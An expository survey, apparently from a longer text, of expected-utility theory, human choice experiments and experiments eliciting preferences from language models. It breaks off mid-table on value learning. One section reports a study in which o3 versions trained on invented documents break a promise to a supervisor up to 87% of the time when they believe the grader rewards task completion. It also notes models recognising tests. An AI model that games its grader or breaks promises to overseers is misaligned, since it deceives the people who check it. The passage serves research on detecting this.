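Before these tests existed, two thought experiments had already suggested that reasonable people might not maximise expected utility. Allais's original version involved millions of French francs. Mongin and Baccelli set it out as a draw from 100 numbered balls:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
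| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais preferred A to B, because A would make him rich for certain, and D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and D pays much more. But A and B differ only on the first 11 balls, where A matches C and B matches D. By Savage's P2, someone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. Mongin and Baccelli add that Allais's lotteries had probabilities but no states, so strictly speaking his choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The choices violate P2 only once someone has assigned the prizes to particular balls.

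Daniel Ellsberg's example from 1961 removes some of the probabilities. In a simplified version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. The bets pay in dollars:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg preferred "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times he chose the bet whose chance of winning he knew (1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "black or yellow"). These choices violate P2 too, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, "red or yellow" pays the same as "red" and "black or yellow" pays the same as "black".

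Ellsberg's choices are a bigger problem than Allais's for an observer who wants to infer beliefs. People who make Allais's choices may have ordinary beliefs about the balls. But if we interpret Ellsberg's choices as Savage would, no probability function fits both, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite.

Allais meant his example as an argument about what is rational, and Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, complains that later writers turned it into a claim about behaviour. The pattern does not appear reliably in experiments. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) quotes a review of 81 experiments from 29 studies, in which Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko found that the pattern is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top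 one. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split the probability equally between the best and worst prizes.

### Fifty portfolios each

The finite tests let researchers examine a person's choices as a whole rather than one pair at a time. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 participants divided a budget among three assets, at prices that a computer varied at random. Each asset paid out in one of three states. Participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid out on it.

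Only 20 participants (13%) were perfectly consistent with any utility function, and none were perfectly consistent with subjective expected utility. But most contradictions were small. By Afriat's measure, the median participant wasted at most 3.6% of the budget. By the corresponding measure for subjective expected utility, 28.6% of participants wasted less than 10%.

Some people clearly avoided the unknown probabilities. One participant nearly always bought equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, which meant that it didn't matter which of those two states occurred. This person scored 0.943 for consistency with some utility function but only 0.660 for subjective expected utility. Dembo and colleagues also tested a model in which the agent gives extra weight to whichever uncertain asset would pay less:

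(2/3) × α × u(lower) + (1/3) × u(known) + (2/3) × (1 − α) × u(higher).

When α is 1/2, this is ordinary expected utility with three equally likely states. When α is 0.6, the lower payment has a weight of 0.4 and the higher one about 0.27. The model raised the participant's score to 0.852. Across all participants, the best value of α was usually just above 1/2, which suggests mild aversion to unknown probabilities.

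That model fitted 42.9% of participants better than a rival did, and the rival fitted 44.8% better. The rival also assumes a single probability function, but it lets people combine probabilities with prizes in ways other than expected utility. If we use whichever of the two fits each person better, half of the participants score above 0.9. With the broadest class of models that Dembo and colleagues considered, which allows for many attitudes to unknown probabilities, 68.2% do. A more flexible model always fits better, so they compared the participants with simulated people who chose at random but were just as consistent with a single probability function. Allowing for unknown probabilities improved the real people's scores more than the simulated people's, so the pattern is probably not just noise.

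*Ever since Allais* (2026) reports the same team's earlier run of the experiment, with 168 people who knew that all three states were equally likely. Their choices were no closer to expected utility than those of the participants who faced unknown probabilities. Most of their departures from it came from basic inconsistency, or from choosing portfolios that were plainly worse than others they could afford. Violations of independence, the axiom that Allais attacked, contributed much less.

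Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) found less support for models of this kind in *Decision Making under Uncertainty: An Experimental Study in Market Settings*. They tested students and a general sample of American adults, using urns and simulated share prices. Most people's choices fitted some utility function, but the vast majority failed the test for subjective expected utility. Only one person in the whole sample fitted maxmin expected utility without also fitting subjective expected utility. How far people's choices departed from expected utility was unrelated to how they answered Ellsberg's questions.

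Experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. The maxmin test that Echenique and colleagues used applies to two states, where buying equal amounts of both assets removes all risk and all doubt about the probabilities. An observer can't easily tell whether a cautious buyer wanted to avoid the risk or the doubt. With a third state whose probability is known, as in Ahn's experiment, a person can remove the doubt and still take a risk. In either case, an observer who used Savage's theorem to infer exact beliefs from such choices would be relying on a model that fits most people only roughly.

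### What might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) argue in *Counterfactual Desirability* that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework accommodates Allais's choices only if the value of what happens can depend on what would have happened otherwise. If winning nothing is equally bad in every case, Jeffrey's formula conflicts with those choices just as Savage's does, even though Averaging is weaker than P2.

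Suppose winning 100 million francs has a utility of 10, winning 500 million has a utility of 12 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. Then C is worth 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 and D is worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2, so D is better. A is worth 10 and B is worth 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 = 10.1, so B is better too. But suppose that winning nothing is worth −20 to someone who could have had 100 million for certain. Then B is worth 10.1 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.9, and A is better. Nobody who chooses between C and D has turned down a certain prize, so winning nothing is still worth 0 in that choice and D is still better.

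To represent such preferences, Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactuals such as "if I had chosen differently, I would certainly have won" to Jeffrey's propositions. The agent can rank a counterfactual without ranking anything it considers impossible, because the counterfactual may well be true even when its "if" part is false. The conditionals that Bradley used earlier to determine probabilities don't help here, because they make no difference to someone who is sure that the "if" part is false, and a person who regrets choosing B is sure that they didn't choose A.

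The same device handles a problem that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either of them. But if the two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them has the same expected utility as either one. Suppose instead that "Bob gets it, but Ann would have if the coin had landed tails" is worth 10, while "Bob gets it, and would have in any case" is worth 8, and likewise for Ann. The toss is then worth 10, and giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 8. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that a rational person need not maximise expected utility.

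Mongin and Baccelli object to saving expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. If "nothing" becomes "nothing, with regret" in option B, then B and D no longer have the same outcome on ball 11, so P2 doesn't apply. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain the choices. Anyone who adds feelings to one outcome should also add them to the others, since winning 100 million can disappoint someone who hoped for 500 million. Mongin and Baccelli prefer theories that keep the outcomes as they are and change how people evaluate them.

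They also divide the draw into two stages. The first stage has an 89% chance of ending the draw with a fixed result, which is 100 million in the choice between A and B and nothing in the choice between C and D. Otherwise the draw goes to a second stage, which pays 100 million for certain under A or C and gives a 10/11 chance of 500 million under B or D. Someone who reaches the second stage and wins nothing has missed the same prizes under B as under D, so it is unclear why losing should feel worse after B.

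Bradley and Stefánsson could answer that only a person who chose B gave up a prize that was certain from the start. Their account is less arbitrary than adding "regret" to one cell of a table, because it uses the same structure for Allais's and Diamond's examples. But it doesn't predict who will feel regret, or how much. To infer that, an observer would need separate evidence, such as how the person ranks different ways of winning nothing. Without it, the observer could explain almost any choice by adjusting the value the person is assumed to place on what might have been.

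Ellsberg's choices raise a similar problem for Jeffrey's framework. If winning $100 is equally good whichever bet wins it, the value of each bet depends only on its probability of winning, and the same contradiction follows. Bradley avoids it by including in each outcome the bet's chance of winning, given what was in the urn. Winning $100 with a chance of 2/3 can then differ in value from winning it with a chance of 1/3. Mongin and Baccelli reject this redescription too. The redescription also makes the observer's task harder, because a preference for betting on red may no longer show that the person thinks red more likely than black.

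### Bets or news

An experimenter who follows Savage can ask people to put prices on bets. Suppose someone is willing to buy or sell two bets: one priced at 60p that pays £1 if it rains, and one priced at 50p that pays £1 if it doesn't. If we sell them both bets, they pay £1.10 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Andrews describes how the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of prices fits some probability function if and only if nobody can use the prices to guarantee the person a loss. The experimenter can therefore check for consistency without waiting to see whether it rains, and can pay people according to their answers, which gives them a reason to think carefully.

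An experimenter who follows Jeffrey and Bolker would ask people which news they would rather hear. Bradley and Stefánsson present impartiality as a test for whether someone thinks two propositions are equally probable. An interviewer could use this test in the same way the observer applied it to the diplomat's postings.

These questions can cover things no experimenter could offer as a prize, such as a diagnosis or a war. But rewarding the diplomat by making her preferred news true would turn the question into a gamble. The interviewer would also have to make sure that she considers only what the news literally means. If she wonders why someone would tell her "Prague or the desk job" rather than just "Prague", she may conclude that the desk job is more likely than she had thought.

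The interviewer can check some answers against averaging, but a complete check is harder. By Bolker's formula, preferring A to B means that ν(A) × P(B) > ν(B) × P(A). All four terms are unknown, and those for disjunctions are sums, so taking logarithms doesn't simplify the problem here as it does in Echenique and Saito's test.

In the portfolio experiments, participants divided money between assets rather than ranking pieces of news, so the results don't show how consistently people would compare disjunctions.

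### People without an opinion

All these methods treat each answer as a preference, but a person may answer without having one. Bradley thinks standard decision theory is essentially right for people who have settled judgements about everything relevant to a decision and have thought through what follows from them. Few of us are in that position. He sees no reason why rationality should require us to have opinions about everything or be aware of every possibility.

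He proposes instead that preferences should be coherently extendable, meaning that the person could fill in the gaps without breaking the axioms. Suppose the diplomat prefers Vienna to the desk job but has no view on how either compares with leaving the service. She could place leaving anywhere in the ranking, so nothing is wrong with her preferences. But if she also preferred "Vienna or the desk job" to Vienna, she would have made a mistake even though she had ranked only three propositions, because no way of filling in the gaps would satisfy averaging.

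Someone with incomplete preferences may have beliefs that are best described by a set of probability functions. An observer could easily mistake this for a lack of data. The second walker's purchases fit any probability of rain from 1/3 to 2/3. The walker may have an exact probability that two purchases can't reveal, or may have no exact probability. More purchases would narrow the range in the first case. They might also narrow it in the second, but only because the walker had to buy something.

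Dembo and colleagues interpret some of the contradictions in their data as signs of incomplete preferences. The median participant made four pairs of choices that contradicted each other directly, as the shopper's did. Only 25 of the 154 participants had a longer cycle without a direct contradiction. People with no preference between two portfolios may well choose one today and the other tomorrow, but so may people who have a preference and make a careless mistake. The test can't distinguish between these two groups.

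Savage's test of adding a small bonus to one option could help distinguish indifference from the lack of any settled preference. If a diplomat is indifferent between a posting to Vienna and leaving the service, an extra £100 a year in Vienna should lead her to choose Vienna. If she still can't decide, and an extra £100 for leaving wouldn't lead her to leave, she probably has no settled preference between the two.

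## What have experiments on language models revealed?

Each person in Ahn's experiment made fifty choices. An experimenter can ask hundreds of thousands of questions of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and start a new conversation each time so that no answer affects the next. But a model's answers can depend on the order of the options, the wording of the question and whether the model writes out its reasoning first.

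### Five hundred sentences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models two sentences at a time from a list of 500 and asked which of the two implied states of the world they would prefer. The sentences included "You receive a kayak" and one about an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The experimenters asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each sentence.

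To get utilities from these counts, they assumed that the utility of a sentence varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average, following a normal distribution:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((average for x − average for y) / spread)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the spread combines the variation in both utilities. If the spread is 1, a model that chooses x 84% of the time values x about 1 unit more than y, and one that chooses x 98% of the time values it about 2 units more. The spacing between utilities therefore comes from how inconsistently the model chooses, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it comes from preferences between gambles.

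In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, and a single set of utilities predicted most choices. Some options were gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This is a useful check because the method doesn't force the spacing between utilities inferred from inconsistent answers to match that inferred from gambles.

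These sentences are more like Jeffrey's propositions than Savage's acts. But the method gives each sentence one number and derives no probabilities from the choices, so it can't separate what a model values from what it believes. A model may rank the kayak low because it thinks it has no way of using one. In other sentences, the model becomes a fry cook at McDonald's, which it presumably considers impossible, so it may be answering for an imagined person. The same problem affects a widely discussed result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this ratio from the utilities of sentences about different numbers of lives. If the model took those sentences to imply different things about the world, the ratio would reflect its beliefs as well as its values.

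One of their experiments comes close to testing Jeffrey's formula. They compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the probability-weighted average utility of wins by individual Democratic candidates. The two were roughly equal, and closer in more capable models. How much this shows depends on where the weights come from. If one candidate's win has a utility of 2 and another's has a utility of 6, the weights can be chosen to give any average between 2 and 6. To test the formula properly, an experimenter has to find the weights independently, for example by asking the model how likely each candidate is to win.

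### Seven versions of the same news

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the finding that these preferences are coherent. They took sentences from the same list and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After discarding sets whose order was doubtful, they had 100 "ladders" of seven steps. They compared every step with 30 fixed sentences from outside the ladder, 20 times each.

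If a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth, and the fourth to some outside sentence, it should also prefer the fifth step to the outside sentence. So the model should choose the ladder's sentence at least as often at each step as at the step below. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed this test. The models chose the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time, so their choices against outside sentences conflicted with their own rankings of the steps.

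This table shows the percentage of sequences that passed for models tested both with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning usually helped, although GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models weren't consistently better, since the medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full model both times. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on sentences about life and species, but only 39% of the time on sentences about personal freedom.

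A sequence can fail the test because of one changed answer out of twenty, even if the model's choices rise steadily overall. A completely flat sequence passes, so a model can score well by ignoring the differences between steps. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest score. Its choices changed little from step to step, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its sequences had a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model. A version of GLM-4.5 that had received only its initial training on text had the lowest score, 10.1%, although 87.4% of its sequences had a significant trend.

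The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Most triples drawn at random from 500 very different sentences contain large differences in value, and a model can rank those consistently while still making mistakes about neighbouring steps on a ladder. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) ran the same kind of test on new material and again found that more capable models are more coherent. A utility fitted to such choices probably predicts whether a model prefers curing a disease to receiving a kayak, but it is less reliable when two options are close in value.

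### Portfolios and unknown odds

Other experiments tested models against standard axioms, using options described by numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter. When one investment had a higher return and lower risk than the other, all twelve chose it. Their scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1.

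The models did much worse when the experimenters added a third investment that was plainly inferior to one of the others. This shouldn't change how strongly a model favours one of the original two over the other, but it often did. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Most models also strongly favoured one position when the two options were identical. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't. This is a problem for any method that infers the spacing between utilities from how often a model chooses each option.

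They also fitted a utility of the form

V = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With a β of 0.003 they are worth about 4.6 and 8.9, so the riskier one is better. With a β of 0.011 they are worth about 3.6 and 0.5, so the safer one is better.

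Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned first. A small Qwen 3 model with reasoning switched on chose almost exactly as if it were maximising expected winnings, with no aversion to risk. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, the Qwen models that had to answer with a single letter were risk averse. The two studies used different tasks and model sizes, but a researcher measuring a model's attitude to risk should specify whether the model may reason before answering.

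The same small model usually preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. Savage's theory allows one such choice, since the model might think the unknown chance is below 50%. But if the model still prefers the known bet after we swap the winning and losing colours, its choices violate the theory in the way Ellsberg described. These experiments either stated the odds or deliberately hid them, so they reveal little about what models believe about the world.

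### Does a stated probability explain a choice?

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it, but its answer may have nothing to do with how it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to check this without knowing the model's values. They showed models descriptions of patients and asked in one conversation for the probability that the patient had a certain illness, and in another for a decision.

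Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% probability of being ill, then diagnoses illness in 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 turn out to be ill, compared with 20 of the other 100, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. No way of valuing right and wrong diagnoses can explain this, provided the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. A second test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

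The models' stated probabilities left something out, but not much for the strongest models. This is reassuring, though the test can't detect every mismatch between the probabilities a model states and the ones it acts on. For example, a model could act as if the probability were 20% whenever it stated 10%, and 30% whenever it stated 20%. It would still pass both tests, because its answers would leave nothing out and its decisions would shift in the right direction.

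### What does a missed illness cost?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues later used a model's stated probabilities to infer its values in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). In cases concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants, the model could diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. This fits Savage's framework because there are two states, ill or not ill, and three acts, and the diagnosis doesn't affect whether the patient is ill. But the probabilities come from asking the model, as in Joyce's approach, rather than from its choices.

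Suppose, for example, that diagnosing a healthy patient as ill carries a loss of 1, missing an illness a loss of 3 and deferring a loss of 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected losses are 1 − p for diagnosing illness, 3p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. A model with these values should rule out illness when p is below 1/6, diagnose it when p is above 1/2, and defer in between. An observer who sees where the decisions change can infer the ratios between the losses. Real decisions don't change at such sharp thresholds, so the researchers assumed that a model is more likely to choose an option the lower its expected loss, and looked for the losses that best explained its decisions. They also asked each model what losses it would use, in general and for specific patients.

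The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, predicted the model's decision. The last two columns cover decisions made after the researchers included a probability in the question, either the model's own earlier estimate or the true figure for similar patients.

| Model | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, specific patient | Fitted costs | Fitted, own estimate supplied | Fitted, true probability supplied |
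|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

When the models were not given a probability, the fitted costs matched 61 to 82% of their decisions, while the costs they reported matched only 24 to 60%. The reported costs exaggerated how much worse it is to miss an illness than to diagnose one wrongly. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to score them. Some models also deferred almost every time. A low cost of deferring can explain this, so those decisions reveal little about the other two costs. For Llama 4, fitting the costs made almost no difference. The four models are no longer among the newest, so the percentages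 may not hold for current ones.

Telling a model what costs to use also had mixed results. Its decisions usually shifted in the direction the requested costs implied, but often by too little or too much. They shifted the wrong way in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal.

### Do the values stay put?

Supplying a model with a probability should change its beliefs but not its values. Yamin and colleagues therefore predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it used the true probabilities with its old costs. Predicted and actual improvement were weakly negatively correlated (−0.26). When they fitted new costs to the decisions made with the probability supplied, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of that rise was automatic, because the new costs were fitted to the same decisions whose improvement they were used to predict. But the costs had clearly shifted, and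 the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost.

Both frameworks assume that learning something doesn't change what an agent ultimately cares about. In Savage's framework, new information changes the probabilities of states but not the utilities of consequences. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the desirability of a proposition can change when beliefs do, as with the swim that might lead to cramp. But after the agent learns E, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E", so a proposition that already includes E keeps its desirability.

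Both frameworks could accommodate some of the shift, because "defer" isn't a final outcome. Its cost depends on what the model expects further tests to reveal, and a reliable probability may make those tests seem less useful. Savage would say that the three costs describe a small world, and Jeffrey would say that the desirability of deferring is an average over what might follow.

This explanation fits another result less well. The inferred costs also shifted when the researchers gave the model its own earlier estimate, which should have given it no new information. Perhaps the model had never acted on that estimate. Suppose it reports a probability of 10% but acts as if the probability were 20%. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 3 and deferring 0.5, it defers. If the researchers then include a probability of 10% in the question and the model uses that number, it rules out illness.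 An observer who assumes that the model used 10% both times will infer that deferring cost at most 0.3 the first time and at least 0.3 the second, even though the model's actual costs did not change.

Yamin and colleagues checked that random errors in the stated probabilities would make little difference. Adding noise that shifted them by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. But this doesn't rule out a consistent mismatch like the one in the example. A number in the question may also prompt the model to calculate instead of deferring out of habit, which would change its decision rule.

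The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, so it doesn't refute the assumption that values stay fixed. But it shows that an observer can't safely predict a model's decisions under one kind of question by combining new beliefs with values fitted under another. The observer would have to fit the values again, or show that they are the same for both kinds of question.

Preferences inferred from one kind of question may predict behaviour poorly in other kinds but better in similar tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a resource that can run out. They also gave the language models 15 standard tests of preferences about money, fairness and the environment. Preferences inferred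 from the tests didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game did help predict behaviour in the others.

Their method allows for limited planning and careless mistakes, so it doesn't treat every poor move as evidence of a strange preference. It still has to assume how the player expects its partner to behave. If a player cooperates because it wrongly expects its partner to reciprocate, the method may infer that the player cares about the partner, which is a version of the umbrella problem.

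### Changing a belief to expose a goal

An experimenter can try to change a model's beliefs instead of measuring them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a model is trying to do what people want or to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers during training. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

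The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while the leaders of OpenAI, the model's developer, want honesty. The other copy's documents implied that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished at all costs. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by using a certain tool, which they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

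One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty seems to have depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did.

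The researchers avoided simply describing the grader's wishes in the question because a capable model might recognise this as a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted. They described two opposing authorities because, when they changed only what one authority wanted in early trials, models inferred that the others wanted the same. A model that wanted to please users could then follow the grader's preference because it thought users shared it.

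To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and tried to identify each model's target from its coding style. They mostly succeeded, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

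This experiment also assumes that the model's values stay the same, but reading that a grader rewards finishing tasks might make a model care more about finishing them. Both copies read about someone who values honesty and someone who values finishing the task, and only the names differ, so any general effect of reading about these values should largely cancel out. There probably was such an effect, since both copies of the early version broke their promise less often after reading the documents than before.

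One choice in which authorities conflict reveals more about a model's goals than many in which they agree, because the conflict leads models with different goals to behave differently. But it can't show why a model wants to please its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid further training that would change its other goals.

### Scoring models for coherence

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to score models, and possibly to train them. The scores use finite tests that de Finetti, Afriat, and Echenique and Saito devised. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the tests check only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Each theorem's conditions are necessary and sufficient, so a model that passes can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers.

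For probabilities, the score is the profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model, divided by the total size of the bets. Someone who pays 60p for a £1 bet on rain and 50p for a £1 bet on no rain, as in the earlier example, is certain to lose 10p in total. That is 5p per £1 bet, so a model with those probabilities would score 0.05. A perfectly coherent model would score 0.

Andrews cites an experiment from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on Afriat's measure, where 1 is perfect. But the choices involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which limited the opportunities for contradictions. As of August 2026, he knew of no one who had applied Echenique and Saito's test, which combines beliefs and values, to a language model.

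A good score shows that some set of beliefs and values fits the model's answers, but those beliefs and values could be terrible. A model that consistently pursued a harmful aim would pass, and training it to be more coherent might only make it pursue that aim more effectively. A perfect score can also be uninformative. A model that always bought equal amounts of every asset, whatever the prices, would pass Echenique and Saito's test, because the test finds contradictions only by comparing unequal amounts. We would learn almost nothing from its purchases about which states it thought likely. Andrews therefore proposes using the scores alongside other ways of evaluating models.

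### Testing averaging and impartiality

These scores all come from the tradition of bets and budgets that includes Savage's theory. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to describe an agent that refines its own values, and lists the conditions its preferences must meet, including averaging and impartiality. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests either condition on a language model. The comparison between a Democratic victory and victories by individual candidates comes closest to such a test.

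Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. To test averaging, we could ask a model to rank A, B and "A or B" by how much it would welcome each as news, and check whether "A or B" falls between the other two.

Impartiality needs a more careful design. Imagine a draw with eight tickets in which one ticket is blue, three are green, two are red and two are gold. A blue or green ticket brings a library 1,000 books, a red one brings nothing and a gold one brings 2,000. If the value of the news is proportional to the number of books, then:

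| News | Expected number of books |
|---|---|
| Blue or red | 333 |
| Green or red | 600 |
| Blue or gold | 1,667 |
| Green or gold | 1,400 |

A model that ranks blue and green equally and meets Bolker's conditions should prefer "green or red" to "blue or red", but "blue or gold" to "green or gold". If it preferred the option with green both times, no set of probabilities and desirabilities would explain its answers.

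A model that reasons well would probably solve this as an arithmetic problem, so we would learn little about its preferences in other settings. The next step would be to leave out the numbers and use events the model has its own expectations about, such as which of five cities will host a conference. Five exclusive possibilities give 31 propositions and 465 pairs to compare. Under Jeffrey's formula, all these comparisons depend on only five desirabilities and four probabilities, since the fifth probability follows from the others. We could fit these nine numbers to most of the answers and see how well they predict the rest. Asking about each pair 20 times would take 9,300 answers, compared with about 420,000 for each model in the experiment by Ajayi and colleagues.

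The results would also provide a new check on stated beliefs. If a model likes two of the cities equally, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every account that fits its preferences. If its answers imply that one is three times as likely as the other, but it says they are equally likely when asked directly, then its stated probabilities aren't the ones behind its preferences. Unlike the medical experiments, this check would require no assumptions about how bad each mistake would be.

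A model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent once we average over both orders, and Buchanan and Foster found strong position effects in most models. Savage's small bonus would also help the experimenter detect this false indifference. If adding ten books to one option doesn't lead the model to choose it in both orders, the apparent indifference probably comes from the position of the options.

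The wording also matters, because a model, like the diplomat, may read a hint into "Oslo or Stockholm". "A Scandinavian capital" might be better if no other Scandinavian capital is among the five. The question should be which news the model would rather learn is true, not which it would choose, so that its decision rule doesn't affect the answer.

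## Which framework should a system that learns human values assume?

A system that learns what people want has to assume that they have preferences between prospects of some kind. Current methods assume different kinds, often implicitly, and each can infer the wrong preferences when a person's view of the situation differs from the system's.

### Routes, refunds and written answers

In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program watches someone act over time. At each step the person is in some state, takes an action, gets a reward that the program can't see, and moves to another state. The program looks for rewards that would make this behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that econometricians have a closely related method. Both fields start from the value of taking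 action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state)

Here r is the reward, and β measures how much the person cares about the future. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

Unlike with Savage's states, the person's action can affect which of these states comes next, so the smoker's decision causes no difficulty. But the program needs the probability of each move between states, and it usually assumes that the person knows these probabilities too. Suppose a driver goes home through a park in 30 minutes when the bridge would take 20. She thinks there is a 50% chance of a half-hour queue on the bridge, so she expects that route to take 35 minutes, but the queues ended last year. A program that assumes she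 knows this will conclude that the park is worth at least ten minutes to her, and may recommend slower, scenic routes when she drives in other towns.

People also act differently on different days. Econometricians and machine learning researchers often model this with a formula in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, but they can interpret it differently. If the driver takes the bridge three days out of ten, an econometrician assumes that she has a reason the observer can't see, such as needing milk from a shop on that side. Many machine learning researchers treat the same pattern as error. A program designed to help her should suggest the bridge on days when she needs milk if the econometrician is right, and never suggest it if she is making mistakes.

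In an assistance game, a robot acts on what it learns about a human's preferences. In Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then lets it go ahead or switches it off. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn from the human's preferences among Savage's acts. They prove that the robot will always defer to a rational human, but will defer to one who makes mistakes only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about her utilities.

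Their example is an employee of an online shop who can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. The states specify what the product cost, whether it works and whether the customer is honest. Benavoli and colleagues don't assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Their robot learns a utility for each act as a whole, without splitting it into the employee's probabilities and utilities. That avoids a doubtful assumption, but it causes trouble when the robot knows more than the employee. Here are two employees who value whole acts alike:

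| | First employee | Second employee |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the customer is honest | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Refund, honest customer | 10 | 18 |
| Refund, dishonest customer | −20 | −4 |
| Ask for product back, honest customer | 4 | 7.2 |
| Ask for product back, dishonest customer | 0 | 0 |

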